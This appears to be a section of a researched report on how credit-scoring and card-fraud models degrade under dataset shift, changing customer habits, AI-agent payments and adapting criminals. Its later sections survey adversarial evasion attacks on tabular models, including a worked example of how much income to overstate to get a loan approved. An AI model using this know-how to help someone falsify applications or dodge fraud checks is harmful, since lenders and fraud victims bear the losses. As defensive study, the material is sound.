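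The profile of student loan defaulters has changed as well. Blake (2026), in *Student loan delinquency is hitting older borrowers hardest*, cites New York Fed data in which the average age of new defaulters was 38.9, up from 36.4 before the pandemic. Under a pure prior shift, the profile would have stayed the same. Among the new defaulters, 56% of those with a credit card were also past due on a card, and 20% of those with a mortgage were behind on it.

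These figures show which conditions were missing from the data used to fit the models, but they don't measure how well any lender's model predicts. A lender that launched a new model in November 2026 on the timetable Gayler describes would have fitted it to applications from roughly November 2023 to November 2024. The 12-month outcome period for the last of those applications ended three months before the conflict began. For an American lender, almost all of the application window falls within the student loan on-ramp, when borrowers could stop paying without going into default.

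## How customers and criminals change what a fraud model sees

A credit model's training data are often two or three years old when the lender starts using the model. Fraud models are usually trained on much newer data, but the payments they score can also change much faster. Customers can start to shop differently within a week, and criminals change their methods in response to the model.

### When honest customers change their habits

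Some changes in spending recur, and *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) found strong periodicity in how card data shift. A firm can prepare for a recurring change by training its model on data that cover the whole cycle, but firms had no earlier cycle to train on for the lockdowns of 2020. Shops closed, and people who had always paid in person began to order groceries and tools online from merchants they had never used. They also sent parcels to relatives they could not visit. A thief with stolen card details behaves similarly, shopping online at unfamiliar merchants and having the goods sent to a new address. A model that compares each payment with the cardholder's habits would therefore have scored many honest payments as suspicious.

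Fraud also moved online. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body, shows that cases of fraud on lost and stolen cards fell by 30% in 2020. Cases of remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by mail order, rose by 12%. These figures include only frauds that caused a loss, so they don't show how many legitimate payments the banks stopped by mistake.

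A small rise in these false alarms can have a large effect. Suppose a model screens a million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and catches 80% of the frauds. It flags 0.5% of honest payments at first, and 1.5% after customers change their habits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 800 |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,995 | 14,985 |
| Total alerts | 5,795 | 15,785 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 13.8% | 5.1% |

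The model catches as many frauds as before, but it produces 2.7 times as many alerts. If investigators still have time for only 5,795 alerts, they can check 37% of the new total. If they picked alerts at random, they would find about 294 of the 800 frauds. They would do better by starting with the highest scores, provided the scores still rank the alerts well. The firm could instead raise its cut-off to reduce alerts, but it would miss more fraud.

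This is concept drift, even though the overall fraud rate and the profile of fraudulent payments have not changed. Honest payments now look more like fraud, so a payment that triggers an alert is less likely to be fraudulent than before.

Real fraud rates are usually lower than 0.1%, which makes the problem worse. The ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026) counted 83.5 billion non-cash payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports that about nine million of these were fraudulent, which is roughly one in 9,300. If one in 10,000 payments were fraudulent, the share of the example model's alerts that were fraud would start at 1.6% and fall to 0.5%. To bring that share back to 13.8%, the model could flag only about 0.05% of honest payments.

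### Payments made by AI agents

An AI agent that finds and pays for what its owner asks it to buy can cause a similar shift. The agent may buy at three in the morning, and if it runs on a remote server, the purchase does not come from the owner's device or location. One agent service may also pay with thousands of people's cards from the same few machines, which fraud teams would normally treat as a sign that a criminal is testing stolen card numbers.

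Some fraud checks depend directly on human habits. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud detection software vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin recommend looking for anomalies in how a customer behaves, even when the login details are valid. An agent has none of its owner's typing or swiping habits. Other checks measure timing. The system in *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), which was tested on payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, counts how many payments a customer has made in the last 10 and 30 minutes. An agent that splits a shopping list among six shops could raise both counts in a minute or two.

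Agents can affect the labels too. If an agent orders the wrong product, the owner may dispute the payment. The Coinbase system defines fraud as a payment that the user is likely to dispute, so the mistake could enter the training data as fraud even though nobody stole anything. The payment is also hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised, because the owner authorised the agent but might not have approved that purchase.

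A firm could reduce false alarms by approving payments from known agents more readily, but this would also give criminals a reason to use the same agents. It is unclear how often fraud models stop agents' payments today, and UK Finance's categories of card fraud do not separate these payments from others.

### How criminals adapt

When a model or a new security check blocks a method that used to work, criminals try other payments, merchants or banks until something goes through. They don't need to know how the model works, since every approval or refusal gives them some information. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* notes that they may instead turn their attention elsewhere.

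British card fraud went through the same process over a decade. Banks introduced stronger authentication, including one-time passcodes, which made stolen card details less useful on their own. Criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the passcodes, then used them to add the cards to digital wallets or to make single purchases. According to UK Finance, the new checks reduced the average loss per case, which in remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Fraud models therefore had to find many more frauds, which were on average closer in size to ordinary purchases.

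Fraud patterns shifted again in the first half of 2026. Remote purchase cases fell by 19% from a year earlier, after campaigns that warned customers not to share passcodes, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. The average loss per case across all unauthorised fraud rose from about £177 to £209. This reversed the 2025 trend, so a model that had learned from that year's data to expect ever smaller frauds would have been wrong.

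A new fraud method causes losses before the firm has labeled examples of it. A merchant often learns about a fraud from a chargeback, the reversal of a payment that the cardholder has disputed, and chargebacks arrive late. Meanwhile, the model keeps approving the same kind of payment. When the firm retrains the model, the training data depend on which payments the previous model approved, because a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback (the selective labels problem).

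If the firm leaves blocked payments out of the training data, the old kind of fraud gradually disappears from the data, and the next model may let it through again. If the firm labels them all as fraud, the next model learns to repeat the old model's false alarms. Tan and colleagues faced this problem with their blocking rules, and they remove a rule only if recent evidence counts against it and it also fails the original test on older data.

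### How investigators' findings mislead the next model

Investigators provide the quickest labels, but mostly for payments the model has already flagged. In the example above, 13.8% of the payments they check are fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of all payments. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) criticises the unrealistic assumption that every transaction is correctly labelled. It credits Dal Pozzolo and colleagues with stressing the importance of accurate, up-to-date labels and proposing a way to learn from investigators' feedback. The pair of classifiers described earlier is one way to do this.

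Correcting for the inflated fraud rate would be fairly easy. It is harder to correct for the model's effect on which kinds of fraud investigators find. Suppose that 1,000 frauds occur in a month, 900 of a familiar kind and 100 of a new kind, and that the model catches 85% of the familiar frauds and 35% of the new ones. Investigators confirm 765 familiar frauds and 35 new ones, or 800 in all. The next month some criminals switch methods, so there are 600 familiar frauds and 400 new ones. At the same catch rates, investigators confirm 510 and 140, or 650 in all.

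The fraud team might think that fraud had fallen by 19%, although it hasn't fallen at all. The new kind makes up 40% of all frauds but only 22% of those that investigators confirm. Investigators confirm 140 of the 400 new frauds, and the other 260 count as genuine payments until customers report them. If the firm retrained its model before those reports arrived and treated every unreported payment as genuine, the training data would contain 140 new frauds labelled as fraud and 260 labelled as genuine. Retraining quickly could therefore teach the model that payments of this kind are usually genuine.

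Later reports correct many of these labels, but not all, because some customers rarely check their statements. A firm can reduce the bias by also investigating some low-scoring payments, but most of those investigations will find no fraud, and they take time the team could have spent on alerts.

### One burst of fraud at Coinbase

Faster retraining is one response to changing fraud, and Tan and colleagues tested how much it helps. They used 16,140 payments that Coinbase's existing controls had allowed over nine weeks, including 813 frauds. They kept every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the honest payments, so the 5% fraud rate is higher than the real one. The higher rate makes alerts look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use, but it doesn't affect the share of frauds that a system catches.

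Tan and colleagues compared their system, SR-Fraud, with CatBoost, a gradient-boosting model that they trained once on earlier data with more than 100 features. They also tested a version of CatBoost that they retrained every month. SR-Fraud instead uses a large language model, which reads the new payment, up to 15 of the customer's most recent ones, and a summary of their timing and amounts. The model then rates the risk from 1 to 5, and the system blocks payments rated 4 or 5.

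Once a week, a language model also reviews past errors and suggests where to look for new rules. An ordinary program then builds candidate rules, checks them against confirmed outcomes and accepts only those with enough evidence. These rules can block a payment at level 3 or release one at level 4, but they can't overturn any other decision.

Both the retrained CatBoost and SR-Fraud had to wait two weeks for labels. In week 8 the number of frauds jumped from 90 to 235, and 206 of them belonged to a coordinated attack that used small payments. The labels from that week would have arrived in week 10, after the test had ended, so none of the systems could learn from the attack.

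SR-Fraud blocked 982 payments. For a fair comparison, Tan and colleagues also had each version of CatBoost block the 982 payments it scored highest. They reported the results only as percentage-point differences from the version trained once.

| Compared with CatBoost trained once | CatBoost retrained monthly | SR-Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blocked payments that were fraud | +3.8 | +6.8 |
| Share of all frauds caught | +4.6 | +8.2 |
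| Share of fraud value caught | +5.4 | +7.3 |
| Share of frauds caught in the week-8 attack | +10.2 | +34.5 |
| Share of 55 high-value frauds caught | −1.8 | +9.1 |

Monthly retraining helped overall, but most of the gap remained during the week-8 attack because the model had last been retrained before the attack began. SR-Fraud did far better during the attack, but across the whole test, none of its advantages over the retrained CatBoost was statistically significant.

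The percentages imply that SR-Fraud caught about 71 more frauds during the attack than the CatBoost trained once, but only 67 more in the whole test, so it caught about four fewer outside the attack. It caught about 50 more than the retrained CatBoost during the attack and 20 fewer outside it. Its overall lead therefore comes from a single attack, and the retrained CatBoost might have done better over nine weeks without one. The result for high-value frauds is also fragile, because 9.1 points is only five frauds.

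The evidence is stronger for comparing each payment with the customer's own history than for updating the rules each week. Without any rules, the language model caught most of the extra frauds in the attack. Rules did help with expensive frauds, but Tan and colleagues had built an initial set before the test began. Compared with keeping that set fixed, weekly updates raised the share of frauds caught by 0.5 percentage points and the share of fraud value caught by 4.3 points.

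That reliance on history is a weakness when honest customers change their habits. For customers with at least three earlier payments, Tan and colleagues replaced each customer's history with that of another customer chosen at random. The language model, working without the rules, then blocked 60.6% of payments, compared with 4.5% when it had the right history. A lockdown wouldn't change everyone's habits this completely, but the result suggests that a system that is good at noticing sudden attacks can still raise many false alarms when honest customers suddenly behave differently.

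Checking new rules also matters. In another version, the language model wrote its lessons as free text and used them the following week without testing them. It blocked 14.8% of payments, compared with 6.1% for SR-Fraud. With no rules in place, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 caught a share of frauds 22 percentage points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

SR-Fraud takes about 1.3 seconds to score a payment, which is too slow for a check that must finish in a tenth of a second. Tan and colleagues propose using it only for risky or ambiguous payments that a faster model has selected. Their test also replays old payments, in which criminals were adapting to the controls Coinbase had at the time, so it can't show how criminals would respond to SR-Fraud. Other researchers can't repeat the test because Coinbase doesn't release the data.

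### How much money criminals take

Loss statistics give some idea of how much pressure fraud models face, if they separate unauthorised from authorised fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission. In authorised fraud, often called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. UK Finance reports both, and LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) gives the latest half-year figures.

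| UK losses | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change on first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £744.2m | £703.4m | £343.5m | −2% |
| Authorised | £484.0m | £576.4m | £316.0m | +22% |
| Total | £1,228.2m | £1,279.8m | £659.5m | +8% |

All the growth is in authorised fraud. The 8% rise in the total implies losses of about £611 million in the first half of 2025, but UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025) gave £629.3 million, which UK Finance has presumably revised since. Measured against the original figure, the increase is about 5%.

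Banks seem to be keeping up with unauthorised fraud. UK Finance estimates that they stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way in 2025. Card fraud losses were also lower as a share of card spending than in any of the previous nine years. UK Finance attributes part of this to investment in detection software, but authentication and customer warnings also help, so the figures don't show how much fraud models contributed.

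Authorised fraud is harder for a model to recognise because the real customer makes the payment, probably from their usual device. Some of these scams redirect money that the victim meant to send to someone else, for example by giving false account details for a house deposit. Banks can catch some of these redirected payments by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. The check does little when the victim intends to pay the scammer, believing them to be a genuine investment firm or an honest seller. Losses from this second type of scam rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, about three-quarters of all losses from authorised fraud.

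Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, and the victim may not realise for years that the investment is fake. UK Finance records the loss only once someone has confirmed the fraud, so many of the cases it counted in 2025 probably started earlier. A model trained on recent payments would also learn from some scams that are still labelled as genuine.

Figures from the rest of Europe are similar, though they are mostly broken down by means of payment rather than into authorised and unauthorised fraud. Cyprus Mail reports that the value of fraud in the euro area rose 8% to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, while the number of fraudulent payments hardly changed. Fraud by credit transfer, a payment sent directly from one account to another, rose about 15% in value, and card fraud fell slightly.

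National figures also show the value of fraud growing faster than the number of cases. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) describes only a marginal rise in the number of frauds. In Belgium, the value rose by 35% and the number by 8%, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). The average fraudulent transfer there was €2,392, compared with €129 for a fraudulent card payment. A model that minimises the number of missed frauds could therefore score well on that measure while missing most of the money.

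In Cyprus, 70% of fraudulent transfer cases involved tricking the payer, and in the other 30% the customer had not authorised the payment. The direction of change agrees with what the EBA (2025) and the ECB found for 2022 to 2024. Manipulation of payers was growing, while strong customer authentication, which requires an extra proof of identity, still worked against the frauds it was designed for.

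### What the figures can say about AI

The most specific official figure comes from the US, where the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints with references to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Those losses are about 4% of the $21 billion total in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, but that total includes other internet crime as well as fraud.

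A reference to AI in a complaint doesn't show that AI caused the loss. Some victims will have been wrong about AI's role, and many others will not have known that a criminal used it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI says the figure may be too low. AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. But $632 million of the $893 million came from investment scams, which tend to cause large losses with or without AI.

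UK Finance's loss tables classify fraud by type, not by the tools used, so they don't show whether AI caused any of the increase. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection products, make stronger claims in the foreword. They say that criminals use AI to write convincing scams and to produce deepfakes for opening accounts, and they predict that AI agents will be criminals' next big advantage. Nasdaq Verafin also estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025, but that figure covers all fraud, not only fraud involving AI.

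Generative AI probably has some effect on fraud. It helps criminals personalise messages, overcome language barriers and impersonate bank employees, according to the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, as reported in The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*. Better payment records alone would not show how large the effect is. If a message persuades a victim to send £5,000 to a given account, the bank's fraud model receives the same transfer whether AI or a person wrote the message.

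## Manipulating the inputs of a credit or fraud model

Many people try to change the information a credit or fraud model uses to assess them. Most are ordinary borrowers who have read advice on how to raise a credit score, and much of what they do is legal. Others lie on an application or adjust a fraudulent payment until it looks legitimate. Economists and computer scientists often treat borrowers as players in a game with the lender, while security researchers study attacks on a fixed model. In both cases, someone is looking for a change to the inputs that takes less money and effort than an approval is worth.

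### Applicants who respond to a score

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) set out the game in *Strategic Classification*. In a slightly simplified form, the lender moves first and chooses a rule f, with f(x) = 1 if it approves an applicant with inputs x and f(x) = 0 if it refuses. The applicant learns the rule and then presents the inputs x′ that maximise

G · f(x′) − c(x, x′).

G is what an approval is worth to the applicant, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing inputs x to x′. An applicant facing refusal will change inputs if reaching some approved x′ costs less than G. The lender anticipates this and looks for the rule that is most accurate after applicants respond.

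Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose original credit score is at least 600. Each extra point costs an applicant €20, and applicants will spend up to €300 to get approved. With a cut-off of 600, the lender also approves people it meant to refuse, because anyone who starts at 585 or above can buy the missing points. If it raises the cut-off to 615, someone at 599 would have to spend €320 and gives up, while someone at 600 spends €300 and gets the loan. The lender now refuses everyone it meant to refuse. However, applicants who start between 600 and 614 have to spend between €20 and €300 to get a loan they already deserved, and the lender refuses any of them who don't know how to raise their score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studies this trade-off with a model in which a lender that protects itself better against gaming imposes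 higher costs on qualified applicants.

If a lender uses one score and knows what it costs applicants to raise it by a point, it can in theory calculate the best cut-off. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for a simple class of cost functions, but proved that the general problem is computationally intractable. Real lenders also don't know what it costs applicants to change each input, and the cost differs from person to person.

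### Gaming and real improvement

In this example the applicants' spending makes them look safer without lowering their risk of default. A lender would rather reward changes that do both, such as setting up automatic payments, but its model captures only correlations with repayment. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule that encourages real improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes the outcome. A lender could test the effect of automatic payments by offering them to a random half of its new borrowers and comparing default rates a year later, but few inputs are that easy to test.

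The lender's next model also learns from data that the current model has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this loop. Each time a firm retrains, it picks the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change, and γ and β describe how sharply the model's error curves. If the response is stronger, the lender may repeat a cycle in which it rewards an input, applicants fake it, the lender drops it, applicants stop faking it, and it looks useful again. Even if retraining converges, the final model is only the best one for the data it produces. A different model might have led applicants to behave in ways that were easier to predict.

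### A field experiment in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by looking at how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested how people respond to such a decision rule. About 1,500 participants installed an app that recorded their phone use and paid them according to what they did. In some weeks, the app offered randomly chosen participants money to change a single behaviour, such as sending more texts, so the researchers could estimate what each behaviour costs to change. In other weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) if an algorithm classified them as, for example, high earners. Some of them also saw the algorithm's formula.

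People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. Simple averages were also easier to change than complicated measures, such as how much a person's call lengths vary.

In the researchers' model, a participant gains b shillings for each extra text, but each one is a little more trouble than the last, so the total trouble of sending Δ extra texts is equivalent to losing (k/2)Δ² shillings. The participant gains most by sending Δ = b/k extra texts. With b = 2 and k = 0.1, that is 20 texts, which add 40 shillings to the reward. If everyone had the same k, the lender could subtract 40 from every score and the ranking would be as good as before. But someone with a cheap texting bundle might have k = 0.05 and send 40 texts, which would add 80 shillings to the reward. The score would then partly measure who has the bundle.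 Halving the weight b halves the number of extra texts and cuts the distortion of the score to a quarter.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight used these estimated costs when fitting the formula, so that it gives less weight to behaviours that some people can change easily. When participants knew the formula, these robust rules predicted better than rules fitted by standard methods. If nobody tries to manipulate the score, a robust rule is somewhat less accurate than a standard one. The stakes in the experiment were also small, and the algorithm predicted traits such as income, which participants had no need to change. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would alter their phone use for months to get a loan, or whether they would repay it.

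### Borrowed credit histories

In the US, someone with a credit card can add another person as an authorised user, and the card's history then usually appears on that person's credit report too. Parents do this to help their children start a credit record. By 2007, firms were charging customers a fee to become authorised users on a stranger's old, well-managed card, a practice known as piggybacking. *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Brevoort, Avery and Canner, 2013) estimated its effect from credit bureau records and found that it could raise scores substantially, especially for people with short or thin credit histories. For a lender this is concept drift, because the same clean report now indicates a higher risk.

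Fair Isaac, which makes the widely used FICO score, announced in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorised-user accounts. This would have made the rented histories worthless, but it would also have taken genuine history away from children and spouses. US rules against credit discrimination require lenders that use credit histories to consider accounts that spouses share. In 2008 the company reversed its decision and kept the accounts in the new score, which tried to identify the rented ones by a method that Fair Isaac did not publish.

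### The smallest change that flips a decision

An evasion attack is the applicant's side of the same game, with the lender's rule held fixed. For a credit model with a cut-off t, the attacker's problem is to

minimise c(x, x′) subject to PD(x′) ≤ t and x′ ∈ Ω.

Ω is the set of records that satisfy the domain constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts these constraints into four kinds. The first prevents some fields from changing, such as a date of birth. The second sets upper and lower limits, and the third requires whole numbers or valid categories. The fourth links fields to each other, as when a total must equal the sum of its parts. Many researchers instead set a budget ε, the largest change they allow, and count how many decisions they can flip within it.

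In a simple example, an applicant has a PD of 8% and the lender's cut-off is 5%. The log-odds of these two figures are −2.44 and −2.94, so the applicant has to lower the log-odds by 0.50. The applicant earns €3,000 a month and makes debt payments of €900. If every extra €500 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.20 in the lender's logistic regression, overstating income by about €1,255 would be enough. The model may also use the share of income that goes to debts, with each percentage point raising the log-odds by 0.03. At €3,000 this share is 30%. An attack that edited only the income field would produce a record with an income of €4,255 and a debt share of 30%, and a simple consistency check would reject it. But a lender usually calculates the share itself. If the applicant claims €3,790, the lender's system lowers the share to 23.7%, and the two changes together lower the log-odds by 0.50.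 The link between the two inputs therefore reduces the overstatement needed from about €1,255 to €790.

### How attacks find the change

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks on models that use tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of fields. The attacker knows the whole model in 23 of the attacks ("white-box"), sees only its answers in 32 ("black-box"), and knows part of it in the other six.

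An attacker who has full knowledge of the model can use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever helps. In a logistic regression this lowers the log-odds by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within the budget. This helps against neural networks, where the best direction changes along the way. In a logistic regression the best direction is constant, so PGD gains nothing over FGSM.

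Ordinary gradient attacks ignore the links between fields, so most of the credit records they produce are invalid. Simonetto and colleagues designed a version, CAPGD, that subtracts a penalty for each broken constraint from the quantity it maximises. After every step, it recalculates any field that is determined by other fields, as the lender's system did with the debt share above. It halves its step size when progress stalls, and it starts once from the real record and once from a random point nearby.

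Gradient attacks don't work directly on decision trees. A tree gives the same score for every debt share between two of its splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and at the splits the score jumps and has no gradient. An attack that follows the gradient will leave the record unchanged, and a careless tester could report the model as perfectly robust. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of tests for fraud models, therefore doesn't count gradient results as valid estimates of robustness for XGBoost, a common program for building ensembles of decision trees, and relies on black-box attacks instead.

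An attacker who knows where a tree model's splits are doesn't need a gradient. If a tree splits at a debt share of 40%, moving from 40.5% to 39.9% may be enough to change its prediction. An ensemble has thousands of splits, so finding the smallest combination of changes that works is a large optimisation problem, but researchers solved such problems long ago. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) reports that this work showed random forests and boosted trees are also highly vulnerable.

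Search attacks need only the model's outputs. A genetic algorithm starts with many altered copies of a record, keeps the best ones, combines and changes them at random, and repeats this over many generations. MOEVA, the version that Simonetto and colleagues use, selects for copies that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that break few constraints. Other methods use only yes-or-no decisions. They test points between a refused record and an approved one to find where the decision changes.

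In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, alters a record to fool it, and hopes the same record will fool the real model. The attacker doesn't need to query the lender's model until the final attempt, but only 15 of the 53 studies in the review tested whether their attacks transferred.

### Attacks on LendingClub loans

Most public evidence on credit scoring comes from LendingClub, an American online lender that published its loan records. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used 1.2 million of these loans, with 28 inputs and nine constraints. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and altered only loans that the model had correctly marked for rejection. The full attack tries CAPGD first, then uses the slower genetic search if CAPGD fails. The table shows the share of bad loans that five kinds of neural network still caught under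 attack.

| Model | No attack | Gradient attack only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

The five networks perform almost equally well without an attack, so a lender could not have guessed that one would withstand attacks much better than the rest. A weak test would also have hidden the problem, since the best earlier gradient attack that respected the constraints failed on every loan against all five networks.

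In the attack study, the attacker could change the inputs by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5, which is a generous budget. If each input runs from 0 to 1, that is enough to move one field by half its range, or each of four fields by a quarter of its range. With changes that large, the application would often describe a different person.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, report much milder damage. They used 396,030 LendingClub loans and let their gradient attacks change only income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of the credit limit in use. Each could move by a tenth of its range. The attacks cut a logistic regression's AUROC from 0.904 to 0.862 and the share of defaulters it caught from 75.8% to 65.0%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the model missed around 1,300 more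 defaulters.

A third attack, DeepFool, stops altering a record as soon as it crosses the cut-off. Under this attack the regression had a higher AUROC, 0.870, but caught only 56.2% of defaulters. The altered records sit just on the approved side, so they disrupt the ranking less, but the lender approves more defaulters. A lender that monitored only AUROC would wrongly judge DeepFool to be the less dangerous attack.

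A tenth of the range can still be a large change. Mean income in the data is about $74,000, and the highest figure in the raw file is $8.7 million. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, but even if the highest remaining income was $500,000, applicants could have added $50,000 to theirs. The attack also didn't have to keep income, debts and the ratio between them consistent.

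The AUROC of 0.90 without an attack is suspicious, since models of LendingClub defaults usually score around 0.7. A widely shared version of the data, which also has 396,030 loans, contains artificial postcodes, and in some of them every loan defaulted. Niewzwaag and colleagues included postcodes among the inputs, so their models may well have learned this shortcut. The gradient attacks could not change a postcode, so they could not make those defaulters look safe, and they might have reduced AUROC more in a model without the shortcut. On loans from a second lender, Prosper, the models ranked loans much less accurately even without an attack, though the attacks and defences compared in the same way.

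### Adversarial training and what it costs

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the firm attacks its own model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered records. Formally, it chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ; x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ,

where L is the model's error on a record with outcome y. The model thus learns from the worst version of each case. In practice firms can't find the exact maximum, so they use an attack such as PGD to get close to it. Niewzwaag and colleagues used a simpler recipe and mixed 20% of altered records into the training data. Their results for a neural network look impressive at first.

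| Training data | AUROC, no attack | Defaulters caught, no attack | AUROC under PGD | AUROC with random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.901 | 77.3% | 0.872 | 0.855 |
| With PGD records | 0.895 | 71.3% | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| With DeepFool records | 0.900 | 78.7% | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| With a mixture | 0.899 | 71.9% | 0.915 | 0.867 |

The network trained with PGD records ranks borrowers better under attack (0.959) than any of the networks does without one, even though an attack shouldn't make the task easier. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the network partly learned to recognise the alteration itself. In their results, the share of good borrowers classified correctly was the same with and without the PGD attack, which means that only defaulters' records had changed. In training, an altered record therefore always belonged to a defaulter. Real applicants who will repay also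 exaggerate their incomes, so a lender should not expect this gain. DeepFool makes smaller changes that vary between records, so the rise from 0.872 to 0.889 is a more believable estimate of what training can achieve.

AUROC fell only slightly, by 0.001 to 0.006. At a fixed cut-off, the PGD-trained network caught fewer defaulters (71.3% compared with 77.3%) but approved more of the borrowers who repaid. The training had mostly shifted the network's probabilities, so a lender could undo much of this change by moving the cut-off. Training against PGD did not protect against random data corruption. Only the mixture gave a little protection against every kind of change.

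Adversarial training can also sharply reduce the share of bad loans a model catches when there is no attack. Simonetto and colleagues applied it to five networks, and two did very well. TabTransformer caught 73.9% of bad loans without an attack and 70.3% under the full attack, and RLN caught 69.5% and 63.0%. VIME's rate without an attack fell by 1.5 points, and it still caught only 10.4% under attack. STG, the most robust network before the training, caught only 15.6% even without an attack, and TabNet stopped rejecting anyone. A lender therefore needs to test an adversarially trained model on ordinary applications before testing it on attacked ones.

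Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, found that adversarial training did not lower a neural network's AUROC on unaltered data from an unnamed credit dataset. Before adversarial training, a PGD attack with a small budget lowered AUROC from 0.735 to 0.658. Afterward, the attack lowered it from 0.743 to 0.666. The drop was 0.077 in both cases, so AUROC under attack improved only because it was higher before the attack. Adversarial training also improved calibration under attack, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual rates from about 8 percentage points to 3.

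Baviskar also reports that the attack raised the portfolio's expected loss by 5%. Expected loss is each loan's PD multiplied by its size and by the share the lender would lose in a default, summed over all loans. The PDs probably come from the attacked model, in which case the 5% is a rise in predicted losses rather than actual ones. The model predicted more defaults because the attack pushed every case towards the wrong answer, which made safe applicants look risky. Real applicants would change their inputs to look safe. That would lower the predicted loss while the true loss rose, which is worse for the lender because nothing in its reports would look wrong.

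### Attacks on card fraud models

Much research on card fraud uses one public file of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. To protect cardholders, its publishers left only the time and amount readable and replaced the other inputs with 28 numbers, each a weighted mixture of the original fields.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, trained a logistic regression on this file and attacked it using FGSM, with full knowledge of the model. The share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56%. They then tested the 36 records that had evaded the regression on a random forest that was not used in the attack. The forest misclassified 34 of them, which gives the 94% transfer rate the study reports. With only 36 records, the true rate could easily be ten points lower. The forest was also trained on the same payments as the regression, and an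 outsider would not have that data.

The attack moved all 28 mixed numbers by 2.2, a change Fok and colleagues describe as subtle. But V28, one of those numbers, has a standard deviation of about 0.33 in this file, so the attack shifted it by more than six standard deviations. The result may not correspond to any real payment. A thief can choose an amount or a shop but can't set V28 directly, and would need to know the secret weights to work out which purchases would produce the desired value.

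The catch rate stayed at 56% for larger budgets. Fok and colleagues suggest that the attack had reached its limit, but an attack on a logistic regression shouldn't have one, because each increase in ε lowers the log-odds of fraud further. Rounding is a more likely cause. If the predicted probability of fraud is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes zero and FGSM changes nothing. The regression may therefore be more vulnerable than the experiment suggests, at least to an attacker who could set the inputs at will.

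### Attacks that see only decisions

An outsider rarely sees a model's gradients or even its probabilities. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only the model's decisions. On credit card approval data, it succeeded in 95.8% of cases against XGBoost, 95.9% against a random forest and 97.4% against a logistic regression, so trees offered little protection. Kazoom and colleagues report that an attack from 2021 succeeded on the same data in only 32% of cases against a decision tree and 60% against a logistic regression, so success rates depend as much on the attack as on the model.

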